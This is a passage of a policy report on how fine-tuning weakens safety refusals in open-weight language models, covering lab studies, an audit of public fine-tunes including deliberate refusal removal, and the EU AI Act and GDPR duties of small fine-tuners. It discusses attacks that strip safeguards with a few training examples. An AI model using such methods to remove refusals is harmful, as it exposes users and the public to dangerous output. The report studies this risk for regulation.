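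They ran each combination only once, so small differences between conditions could be due to chance, but a gap as large as 5% against 69% is unlikely to be. They then rewrote whole instructions to sound alarming, discarded any that a classifier judged harmful, and found that training on the rest substantially weakened safety in three models. The harmless datasets from earlier research did comparatively modest damage in the same set-up.

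If Wang, Hu and colleagues are right, the firms most at risk are those with legitimate business in sensitive subjects. A pharmacy's data might include questions about lethal doses, and a criminal law firm's might describe assaults in detail. Such firms may be fine-tuning because the original model refuses too many of their questions. Their data would then answer questions the model refuses, and that mismatch is what causes the damage. The researchers didn't test real business data, so this is still a prediction.

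In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's weights change as fine-tuning makes it less safe. They trained one copy of a model on harmful data and another on examples of safe behaviour, and used the resulting changes in the weights to define a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a public dataset of questions and human-written answers, and measured at each step how far the weights had moved in each direction.

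The weights drifted steadily in the danger direction and hardly moved in the safety direction. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of that drift, then collapsed to below 1 as the drift slowed. Researchers sometimes describe this as leaving a "safety basin", a region in which small changes to the weights do little harm. The two-word calculation above shows the same pattern, though Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't explain the collapse that way. Their safety score comes from a model that rates replies, so we can't convert it into a harmful-compliance rate.

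The same idea gives each training example a risk score. If Δ is the change that one example would make to the weights, then:

risk = (movement of Δ in the danger direction) − (movement of Δ in the safety direction)

A positive score means the example moves the model more towards the harmful copy than the safe one. An ordinary content filter can't detect this, because the example's text may contain nothing harmful.

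Fraser and colleagues had a Llama model answer the questions in the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, then fine-tuned the model on its own answers. Harmful answers increased much less than when they trained it on answers written by people. This fits the idea that the gap between the training answers and the model's own answers matters. If the mechanics of training caused the loss of safety, training on the model's own answers should have done the same damage.

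### What ordinary training jobs do

Most of these experiments use data or settings that a firm would have no reason to choose. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues tried to copy what a firm would do. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models on harmless tasks with right and wrong answers, tried several adapter settings, and picked the version that performed best at the task. They then asked it 1,840 harmful questions, and Llama Guard, a separate model that screens text for harmful content, judged the replies.

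The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard called harmful.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Maths problems | Science questions with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

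The two very high figures, 48.7 and 35.8, are misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard classed many of those letters as unsafe, even though a reply of "C" wouldn't help anyone build a bomb.

Apart from those two, the largest increase is about 8 percentage points, and most changes in the 8-billion-parameter models are under 3 points in either direction. Qwen3 4B became much safer on three of the four tasks. These results are milder than those of Qi and colleagues and probably closer to what a careful firm would see with a recent model, although school science questions and business emails are different kinds of data.

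Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, and the share of harmful requests that the models carried out rose substantially in every case. Their paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions released without that tuning. If those are the versions they used, the models had little safety training to lose, and the experiment is weaker evidence that fine-tuning damages a model's safeguards.

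### The audit of public fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi's audit is the most direct evidence of what people have actually uploaded, which laboratory experiments can't show. They collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four of the small models with the most derivatives on Hugging Face in January 2026. A keyword search narrowed these to 1,298 whose model cards discussed fine-tuning or safety. An AI model then checked whether each card documented the task, the method, the training data and any safety intent or measures. Only 147 cards, about 11%, documented anything about safety. From the better-documented models, Han and Takahashi picked a varied set by hand, including some that people had made unsafe on purpose.

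They tested two main groups of models, derived from Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Of the 15 benchmarks, five cover harmful requests (including attempts to trick the model), five cover help with cyberattacks, three cover over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), and two cover general knowledge and reasoning. Each benchmark counts equally within its category, however many prompts it has.

The table shows how many points each model lost compared with the original developer's safety-trained version. A negative number means the model did better than the original.

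| Fine-tune, by purpose | Original | Safety lost | Over-refusal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Meta's untuned base model) | Llama | 17.5 | −3.5 |
| Conversation, trained on content-safety data | Llama | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| Calling software functions, version 2 | Llama | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Writing code | Llama | 3.1 | −12.6 |
| Assessing cyber threats | Llama | 2.0 | −10.3 |
| Deliberate removal of refusals | Llama | 1.9 | 2.0 |
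| Calling software functions, version 1 | Llama | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Llama | −6.2 | 0.5 |
| Competitive programming | Qwen | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| Dialogue, trained on harmful data | Qwen | 2.7 | 18.6 |
| Screening other models' text | Qwen | −0.5 | 23.0 |
| Using software tools | Qwen | −18.5 | 29.7 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but that average includes Meta's base model, which had not been fine-tuned. The average falls to about 3.1 points without the base model, and to about 1.3 if the worst fine-tune is also excluded. One of the seven fine-tunes became safer.

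Oddly, the maker of the worst fine-tune trained it on a dataset about content safety. Han and Takahashi compared one layer of the models' weights and found that this model and the code-writing model both differed from Meta's safety-trained model by 18.3%, exactly as much as Meta's untuned model did. No other Llama fine-tune differed by more than 3.8%. The makers of those two models therefore probably started from the untuned model, in which case their models never had Meta's safety training to lose. The five remaining fine-tunes, including the one whose maker had removed its refusals on purpose, lost an average of 0.9 points.

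The law could require a small firm to choose the safety-trained version of a model. This costs nothing, and in this group it seems to have made more difference than anything that happened during training. But the two versions can have nearly identical names, and a beginner may not know which one to pick.

The Qwen group showed no average loss of safety, but individual models varied widely. The programming model lost 13.5 points and the tool-using model gained 18.5. The tool-using model also refused far more harmless requests. A firm that looked only at the safety score would not notice this problem until customers complained.

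Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 27B. On average, the Llama derivatives gained 1.4 points of safety and the Qwen derivatives lost 2.3. Across all four groups, every fine-tune made for writing code lost between 3 and 13 points. This is the closest thing to a pattern in the audit, but there were only four such fine-tunes, and one was probably built on an untuned model.

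Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models by hand, so their averages don't describe the hub as a whole. They also gave every model the same standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests politely. A small firm's product might have no such instructions, so the audit may understate the loss of safety in practice.

### Medical, legal and financial models

Several teams have tested publicly available models fine-tuned for professional fields, mostly medicine. Most found the specialised models less safe, but it is often unclear whether fine-tuning was the cause.

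Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, wrote 1,100 dangerous medical queries on subjects such as covert poisoning and overdoses. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. Three public medical fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2%. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that medical fine-tuning can make models more dangerous, but that holds only if the makers started from Instruct, the safety-trained version. The model that scored 4.8% has "Instruct" in its name, which suggests that its maker did. The other two models don't, so some of the difference may predate their medical fine-tuning.

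*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, avoids this problem by comparing medical models with the Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and its medical version scored 4.50, where higher is safer. The loss was larger in the 32-billion-parameter version. These results are better evidence that medical training itself can reduce safety, although they concern only one developer's models.

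*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested models controlling a simulated care robot by giving them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. It compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit overall.

That result is weak evidence of how much safety fine-tuning removes, because open-weight models did so badly as robot controllers. The median open-weight model violated medical ethics in response to 72.8% of the harmful instructions, so most had little safety to lose. Perhaps training a model to refuse in conversation doesn't carry over well to tasks where it responds with robot commands. A firm that builds such a tool could start with a model that is already unsafe, and comparing the fine-tuned model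 with the original would not reveal the problem.

The evidence for law and finance is more limited. *TRIDENT* (2025) tests 19 general and specialised models against professional codes of ethics, including those of the American Bar Association and the CFA Institute, which certifies investment professionals. Strong general models met basic expectations, but specialised ones often failed. However, the strongest general models are usually larger and better funded than the specialised ones, so we can't attribute the whole difference to fine-tuning.

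### Why the results differ

Laboratory studies and audits of public models disagree partly because they examine different models. Most laboratory studies fine-tune a safety-trained model and measure how much safety it loses. Audits include some models that never had safety training, which makes fine-tuning look more damaging than it is, and others whose developers added their own safety data, which hides some of the damage.

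Researchers studying the damage also look for data that causes it. For example, He and colleagues searched for the 100 most harmful examples, and Wang, Hu and colleagues wrote examples to provoke refusals. Those experiments show what damage is possible. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose settings for good performance, as most firms would, and found much smaller changes.

Even the effect of training for longer is unclear. Qi and colleagues found slightly less harm after five passes over the data than after one, while another early study found more harm with each pass. Fraser and colleagues found that harm rose or stayed at its higher level as training continued. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then recovered. Nobody can yet tell the company whether the office assistant's three passes are better or worse for safety than one.

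### How far to trust a safety score

Chance affects the scores a good deal. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the order of the data and other arbitrary choices. In the most extreme case, otherwise identical models carried out from 73% to 82% of harmful requests. Repeating a test on the same model can also change the score, because a model's output is usually partly random.

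The choice of test can change whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, it gave harmful replies much less often than the original on one set of questions and more often on another. The result also depends on whether the judge looks for refusals or for harm. If a model declines to help with a crime but explains the law on it, a judge looking for refusals may count the reply as compliance, while one looking for harm would count it as safe. For Llama 3.2 1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

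Han and Takahashi used three AI judges and took the majority verdict. All three judges agreed on only 22% of some 276,000 replies from models the researchers had repaired. The majority counted one reply as a successful attack although it began "I'm sorry but I cannot assist on this topic". Han and Takahashi's tests also rated about 44% of replies from Meta's own Llama 3.2 1B Instruct as unsafe (a safety score of 55.8 out of 100). In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, Llama Guard flagged 9.4% of the same model's replies. Han and Takahashi's questions included more tricks, which accounts for some of the gap. Since measurements of the same model differ by about 35 points, an average loss of 1 or 3 points means little.

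A small firm faces the same uncertainty with fewer test requests. A test of 200 harmful requests would clearly show a rise from 2% to 15%. But a rise from 2% to 5% would mean 10 harmful answers instead of 4, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. With 1,840 requests, chance would be very unlikely to produce the same rise. A small test can therefore detect a large loss of safety, but the firm would need a much bigger one to detect the modest losses that seem most common.

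The developer should also read a sample of the replies. Reading the multiple-choice model's single-letter replies would show that it had a different problem from the one its score suggested.

### From lost refusals to actual harm

These studies all count bad answers to test questions and don't measure whether anybody was hurt. Williams and colleagues found few verified cases, but that is weak evidence of safety. A job applicant who is ranked unfairly may never learn that a model was involved, let alone that somebody had fine-tuned it, and the firm that supplied the model has little reason to publicise the mistake.

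The harm from lost refusals also depends on how often people make harmful requests. Suppose one of the 10,000 questions the office assistant gets each month is harmful. If it complies with 2% of harmful requests, it would give a harmful answer about once every four years. At 15%, it would give nearly two a year. Some of those answers would contain nothing the employee couldn't find with a search engine. The same loss of safety would be much more serious in a public chatbot with millions of users.

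A better study of the problem would be fairly cheap. Researchers could draw 400 fine-tuned language models at random from Hugging Face, favouring those with more downloads, and compare weights to identify the original version of each. They could then test every model and its original three times, with and without instructions to refuse, and have people check a sample of the verdicts. At $20 a test, the 1,200 tests of the fine-tuned models would cost $24,000, plus staff time and the tests of the originals. If a fifth of the models scored at least 10 points lower than their originals, the margin of error on that share would be about 4 percentage points.

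That would still leave out models that firms never upload. To include them, researchers could ask a few dozen small firms for their training data under a confidentiality agreement and fine-tune the same model on each set, with several random seeds. They could also ask for anonymised logs to see how often users make requests that a safe model should refuse. If the safety losses were concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as coding or medicine, lawmakers could require tests for those and exempt office assistants. If the losses were hard to predict, every fine-tuner would have a reason to run at least a short test.

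## What the EU AI Act asks of a small fine-tuner

The EU AI Act doesn't require the four-person company to run a safety test on its office assistant. If the company sold the same software for ranking job applicants, it would have to test it thoroughly and meet many other requirements. The company's duties depend on whether the Act bans the use, treats the company as a model provider because of its fine-tuning, classifies the product as high-risk, or requires the company to tell people about the AI, and on whether an open-source exemption applies.

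According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The fine-tuned weights are a model, and the assistant built around them, with its chat window and its link to the client's leave calendar, is a system. The company is the system's provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The client firm is a "deployer", the Act's word for a professional user.

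Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text with the changes marked. The Act covers individuals as well as companies, and providers outside the EU if they supply the EU market. Supplying a model or system counts only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", but this can include supplying it for free. A hobbyist who uploads an adapter and earns nothing from it may therefore fall outside the Act. The Act probably covers a freelancer who makes adapters on commission, as well as a company that gives a model away to attract customers.

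### Banned uses

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and recognising emotions at work. Answering questions about leave and train fares does not resemble any of them. If a client asked for a feature that judged from employees' voices whether they were angry, the Act would allow it only for medical or safety reasons.

The newest ban matters more to people who fine-tune image models. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material. A supplier also breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design or training makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant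 technical modification. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

A supplier can therefore break the ban by accident. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes an image model for fashion photography, and the training weakens the original developer's safeguards. If customers can then easily use it to make fake nude images of real people, the firm may be breaking the law even though it never advertised that use. This is the closest the Act comes to penalising a small fine-tuner directly for weakened safeguards.

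The ban applies less clearly to the celebrity adapters that users shared on Civitai. The ban covers systems, and an adapter can't make an image until someone loads it into a base model. A website that runs adapters for its visitors supplies a system, but a person who uploads only the file could argue that they don't. The ban is too new for the courts to have settled this.

### The one-third threshold

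A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission counts any model that took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, images or video. The 8-billion-parameter model behind the office assistant easily qualifies, so its original developer is a model provider.

A company that fine-tunes the model becomes a model provider too only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. For the office assistant, assuming the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the figures are:

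- Original training: 6 × 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 7.2 × 10²³ calculations
- One-third threshold: 2.4 × 10²³
- The company's fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 30 million tokens = 1.4 × 10¹⁸

The company's training compute is about 170,000 times smaller than the threshold. The actual gap is slightly larger, because training an adapter takes less arithmetic than the formula assumes. To reach the threshold, the company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost $2.4 million at the rate it paid for its $14.40 job.

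The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give fallback thresholds for fine-tuners who can't find out or estimate how much computing the original developer used. For a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, the fallback is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The company would still use only about 1/23,000 of that lower amount. But the fallback is about a seventh of the true threshold for this model, so fine-tuners face a stricter rule when the original developer keeps its figures secret.

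A company that crossed the threshold would have duties only for its modification. It would have to document its changes and the new training data, while the original developer would remain responsible for the rest of the model. The Commission expects fine-tuners to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and says this lets most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

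### Why the threshold misses lost safety

Like the American compute thresholds, this one does not cover small fine-tuning jobs that make a model much less safe. Repeating Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on the 8-billion-parameter model, with 200 tokens per example and five passes, would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations, or one 500-millionth of the threshold. A company that trained the same model on 6 trillion tokens of scientific papers and then carefully repeated its safety training would cross the threshold, even if the result was safer than the original.

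Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the duties of an ordinary model provider are mostly paperwork. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give information to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two. None of these duties limits how many harmful requests a model may carry out.

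Only providers of models with systemic risk, including open-source ones, have to test how their models stand up to attack and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk only if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about 14 times as many as the office assistant's model took. Unless the Commission designates that model individually, nobody in the assistant's supply chain has a duty under the model rules to keep its refusals working. Orrick's lawyers found that the guidelines don't settle who must keep a model compliant after a small modification, but for a model of this size, little safety work depends on the answer.

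For the largest open-weight models, the burden falls on the original developer, which must assess the risks that could arise from the model's use. These should include the risk that someone will remove its refusals. A person who did so would become a provider only after using a third of the original computing, which is at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for a model above the systemic-risk line. This threshold, set by the Commission, does not depend on what the fine-tuner changed or knew. Williams and colleagues would instead cover fine-tuners who knowingly and significantly alter the safeguards of a regulated model.

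The Commission could change its approach without new legislation. Its guidelines aren't binding, it promises to consider each case individually, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The threshold is also only a proxy for the guidelines' broader test, which treats a modifier as a provider when the change significantly affects a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from one of the most capable models might meet that test, but removing them from an 8-billion-parameter model that previously posed no systemic risk probably wouldn't.

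### When the assistant becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or it may have one of the purposes on a list that includes exam marking, credit scoring and recruitment. The list also covers software that decides on promotions or monitors how well people work, but not software that tells employees how to book leave.

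The list also includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications" and evaluate candidates. So the company would be supplying a high-risk system if it built the applicant-ranking tool the client asks for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives a similar example. A firm sends a general chat system a job description and a batch of CVs with some standard instructions, and gets back a shortlist. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it hasn't modified the model.

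The company could raise its assistant's harmful-compliance rate from 2% to 15% without acquiring any new duty, while a paragraph of new instructions could bring it under the heaviest rules in the Act. Focusing on use makes sense because an applicant can lose a job through a biased ranking whether or not the model still refuses to explain bomb-making. But it leaves general-purpose products, such as a public chatbot built on a badly damaged model, with very little regulation.

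Article 25 determines who has the high-risk duties when someone changes a system. The company has these duties if it sells the assistant for ranking applicants. If the client starts using the assistant to rank applicants without telling the company, the client becomes the provider of the changed system and takes over the duties.

In that case, the company would still have to give the client technical documents, explain known faults and provide access for testing. A four-person company can avoid this work by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Schnurr points out that nobody has settled where the statement must appear, or whether the company must also try to block the forbidden use by technical means.

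Casual use is harder to classify. In another of Schnurr's examples, staff in a human resources department rank candidates themselves but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this makes their employer the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn a great many ordinary users of AI into such providers. An assistant that can act on its own might also start sorting applications as part of a larger task, even though nobody had decided to use it for recruitment.

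The Act has an exception for systems on the list that don't materially influence decisions, such as a tool that only does preparatory work, which might include converting every CV to the same layout. A tool that ranks applicants almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because the exception never covers profiling, which includes automatically evaluating how well someone is likely to do a job. A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasons and register the system. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exception could be narrower than many providers expect.

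### What a high-risk provider has to do

Before it could sell the ranking tool, the company would have to:

1. identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level;
2. examine its training data for bias and gaps;
3. test the tool against measures and pass marks that it has chosen in advance;
4. build in automatic logs and a way for a person to override the results;
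5. write technical documentation and instructions for the client;
6. set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and complaints;
7. assess whether the tool meets the requirements, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database.

After the sale, it must monitor how the tool performs, report serious incidents and keep its documents for ten years. The client must assign a competent person to oversee the tool and, before using it at work, tell workers' representatives and the people affected. A rejected applicant who believes the decision harmed their rights can ask the client to explain the tool's part in it.

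For the third step, the company would need something like the test with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It might decide beforehand to sell the tool only if the average difference in rank within a pair is less than one place in a list of fifty. The Act requires only that the measure and pass mark suit the purpose, so the company chooses both. A careless company could set itself an easy test, though it would have to show the results to an inspector who asked.

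The second step is harder for someone who builds on another developer's model. The company can examine its own 40,000 emails but not the 15 trillion tokens the original developer used. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. On a plain reading, Alibaba would owe the company such an agreement if the company built its tool on Qwen.

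That seems hard to do for a model with 151,448 derivatives, unless Alibaba published standard terms for everyone. Elsewhere, the Act excuses providers of open-source models from giving documentation to the firms that build on them, as long as the providers publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. This exemption encourages developers to release their models, but it may also leave a small firm fully responsible for a high-risk product, with no clear way to get the information it needs to check that product.

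### Substantial modification

Someone who fine-tunes a high-risk system again after it is on the market becomes its provider if the change is a "substantial modification", and the system then needs a new assessment. To count as substantial, the change must be one that the original provider didn't plan for in its assessment, and it must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Schnurr traces the idea of substantial modification to older EU product law.

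Schnurr's main example is a shop chain that buys a tool for screening applicants to junior jobs. Its human resources department then feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. This is likely to be a substantial modification. Schnurr finds other cases much less clear:

- The chain uses the unchanged tool for all its vacancies instead of only junior ones.
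- It retrains the tool on the latest year's applications, and the accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring through settings that the supplier provides.
- The supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one, and the predictions change significantly.

The company could avoid some of this uncertainty by planning its updates. Suppose it states in its first assessment that it will retrain the ranking tool every three months on the same kind of data, repeat the paired-application test each time, and withdraw any version that fails. Retraining within those limits should not count as a substantial modification. Schnurr observes that a provider can choose how broadly to describe its plans, and so influence who has to pay for later assessments. Many small updates can also add up to a large change, so Schnurr suggests that regulators consider reviewing them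 together periodically, but admits this would add to the burden.

Even a planned update can cause problems for other tools that depend on the updated one. In Schnurr's hospital example, a supplier retrains its surgical risk-scoring tool on more recent patients, as planned. Two other tools use that score, one to suggest doses of anaesthetic and one to decide when to alert ward staff. Both may now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them with, even though neither tool has been changed.

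The EU AI Act's rules on substantial modification have little effect on fine-tuned models shared on a model hub. A substantial modification is a change to a high-risk system that its provider has assessed, and an ordinary open-weight model isn't a high-risk system. Someone who removes Llama's refusals therefore hasn't made a substantial modification under the Act, however much the model's behaviour has changed.

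### Transparency and the open-source exemption

The company does have some transparency duties for its office assistant. It must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A line at the top of the chat window would be enough. It must also mark the assistant's output in a form that software can detect. This is harder, because hidden marks are less reliable in text than in images, and people can remove them by rewriting a few sentences. The Act requires the marking to be effective only as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account.

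These duties began on 2 August 2026, except that the marking duty starts on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. The Commission published guidelines on the duties on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*), so a small firm had less than two weeks to read them before the first duties took effect.

The open-source exemption would remove almost none of the company's obligations. The Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve banned practices or carry transparency duties. Those exceptions cover nearly all the rules that could affect the assistant. If the company released the assistant under an open licence, it would still have to tell users they were talking to AI. It would mainly escape a mild duty, already softened by the 2026 amendments, to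 support its staff's understanding of AI.

The separate exemption for open-source models also means non-EU providers don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission says the exemption doesn't apply if the provider charges for the model. A small fine-tuner below the one-third threshold has none of these duties anyway, so the exemption matters mainly to original developers.

### Relief for small firms

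The Act gives some relief to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The 2026 amendments extended much of this relief to small mid-caps (SMCs), which have fewer than 750 staff and either an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

| Relief | SMEs | SMCs |
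|---|---|---|
| A simplified form for technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept | Yes | Yes |
| A quality management system scaled to the size of the firm | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified compliance with some parts of that system | Yes, extended in 2026 from firms with fewer than ten staff | Not mentioned in that article |
| Priority in national regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision | Yes, and free of charge | No |
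| Priority in an EU-level sandbox, if the AI Office sets one up | Yes | Yes |
| Lower fees for outside assessment | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes, except for banned practices |

The sandboxes could be especially useful to the company. A regulator would help it identify risks and give it a written report that it could use in its assessment. If it followed the regulator's guidance in good faith, it couldn't be fined under the Act for what it did in the sandbox, though it would still be liable for any damage. But EU countries have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, and a regulator can help only a limited number of firms at once.

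The Act greatly reduces the maximum fines for SMEs. An SME's maximum is the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of its worldwide turnover, while a large company's is the higher of the two. The table shows the maximum for three hypothetical firms with turnovers of €400,000, €150 million and €10 billion.

| Breach | Four-person company | SMC | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €28,000 | €35 million | €700 million |
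| High-risk or transparency duties | €12,000 | €4.5 million | €300 million |
| Misleading information given to an authority | €4,000 | €1.5 million | €100 million |
| Duties of a model provider | €15 million | €15 million | €300 million |

The last row has no reduction for small firms. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would hardly fine a four-person company €15 million. Such a company is also very unlikely to become a model provider.

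A €12,000 fine is a weak deterrent for the company behind the ranking tool. If full compliance cost €200,000, the company would save money by ignoring the rules even if it were certain to be caught. A regulator's power to order it to stop selling the tool is a stronger deterrent. Large clients may also refuse to buy software without a CE mark, because they have their own duties and face much larger fines.

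The Act adjusts paperwork, fees and fines to a provider's size, but it sets the standard a system must meet by its risk. A small provider of a high-risk system must still manage risks, check its data, keep logs, provide for human oversight, make the system accurate and secure, monitor it and report serious incidents. The Act expressly keeps these duties in place for providers that use the simplified quality system. The bans and the transparency rules also apply regardless of size.

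### Dates and missing guidelines

The amendments gave providers of high-risk systems more time. Before them, the duties for recruitment tools would have applied from August 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties, including fines; transparency duties |
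| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

High-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The company could therefore start selling its ranking tool in November 2027 and avoid these duties as long as it made no significant changes to the design. This rewards firms that launch early and then avoid improving their products. If retraining a tool to remove a bias counted as a significant change, a firm might have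 a reason to leave the bias in place.

Small firms also need guidance that has been slow to arrive. The Act required the Commission to explain by 2 February 2026 which systems are high-risk, but it was still consulting on a draft in July. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists other planned guidelines, including some on substantial modification and some on which parts of a quality management system smaller firms may simplify. According to Schnurr, the AI Office was still working on the substantial modification guidelines in June 2026, and it is unclear whether the Commission had published either set by early December. Until it publishes the guidelines on quality systems, the company won't know which parts of its own it may simplify.

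### Too heavy or too light

The ranking tool is the strongest example for people who think the Act is too heavy. A company that spent $14.40 on training might need a year of work and outside legal advice before it could sell the result. Schnurr also warns that if regulators treat too many updates as substantial modifications, firms may stop improving their systems to avoid another assessment. Schnurr's paper appeared in a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification. But the concern applies even more to a firm with four employees, which can't spread the cost of repeated assessments over millions of customers.

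The opposite criticism, that the Act exempts too many developers, fits the office assistant better. Harris's objection to exempting small developers applies to the one-third threshold, which leaves out practically everyone who fine-tunes a model, including those who remove its safeguards on purpose. Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests before and after fine-tuning. This would measure any loss of safeguards directly and cost the company far less than the high-risk duties.

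Defenders of the threshold can reply that fine-tuning usually does modest damage and that few people have shown it causing real harm. A rule based on computing power is also easy to apply, since the company can quickly work out that it isn't a model provider. A rule based on lost safety would require an agreed test, and scores from existing tests can differ by 35 points on the same model. The Commission would have to choose a test and defend its choice before it could tell a small firm that its model had become too unsafe.

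## How the GDPR scales duties to risk and cost

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires firms to take "appropriate" measures to protect personal data. It sets no fixed test, so each firm has to work out what is appropriate from the risk and the cost. The law covers the handling of personal data, so it doesn't prohibit a model that explains bomb-making. But it already applies to many small fine-tuners, and it gives lawmakers eight years of experience with a duty that depends mainly on risk.

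### When a fine-tuner becomes a controller

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person. The four-person company's 40,000 emails contain names, travel dates and requests for time off. The company decided to train a product on them, so it is the controller for that training.

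This is true even if the emails came from a helpdesk that the company ran for a client. The company was probably a "processor" there, which means it handled data on someone else's instructions. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. The cloud service that runs the training job is normally a processor too, and the company needs a contract covering what the service may do with the emails.

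The GDPR exempts hobbyists' purely personal or household activities, such as fine-tuning a model on their family's messages. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that this kind of exemption does not cover publishing other people's data on the open internet. A European hobbyist who trains an adapter on photographs of an actress and uploads it to Civitai is therefore probably a controller.

Some emails about leave will mention illness or pregnancy, and the GDPR forbids the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that if a firm collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. The company could delete emails that contain words such as "surgery", but it would probably miss a few that mention health.

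### Duties that depend on risk and cost

The table shows how the main duties scale.

| Article | Duty | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Comply with the law and be able to show it | The nature and purpose of the use; the likelihood and severity of harm |
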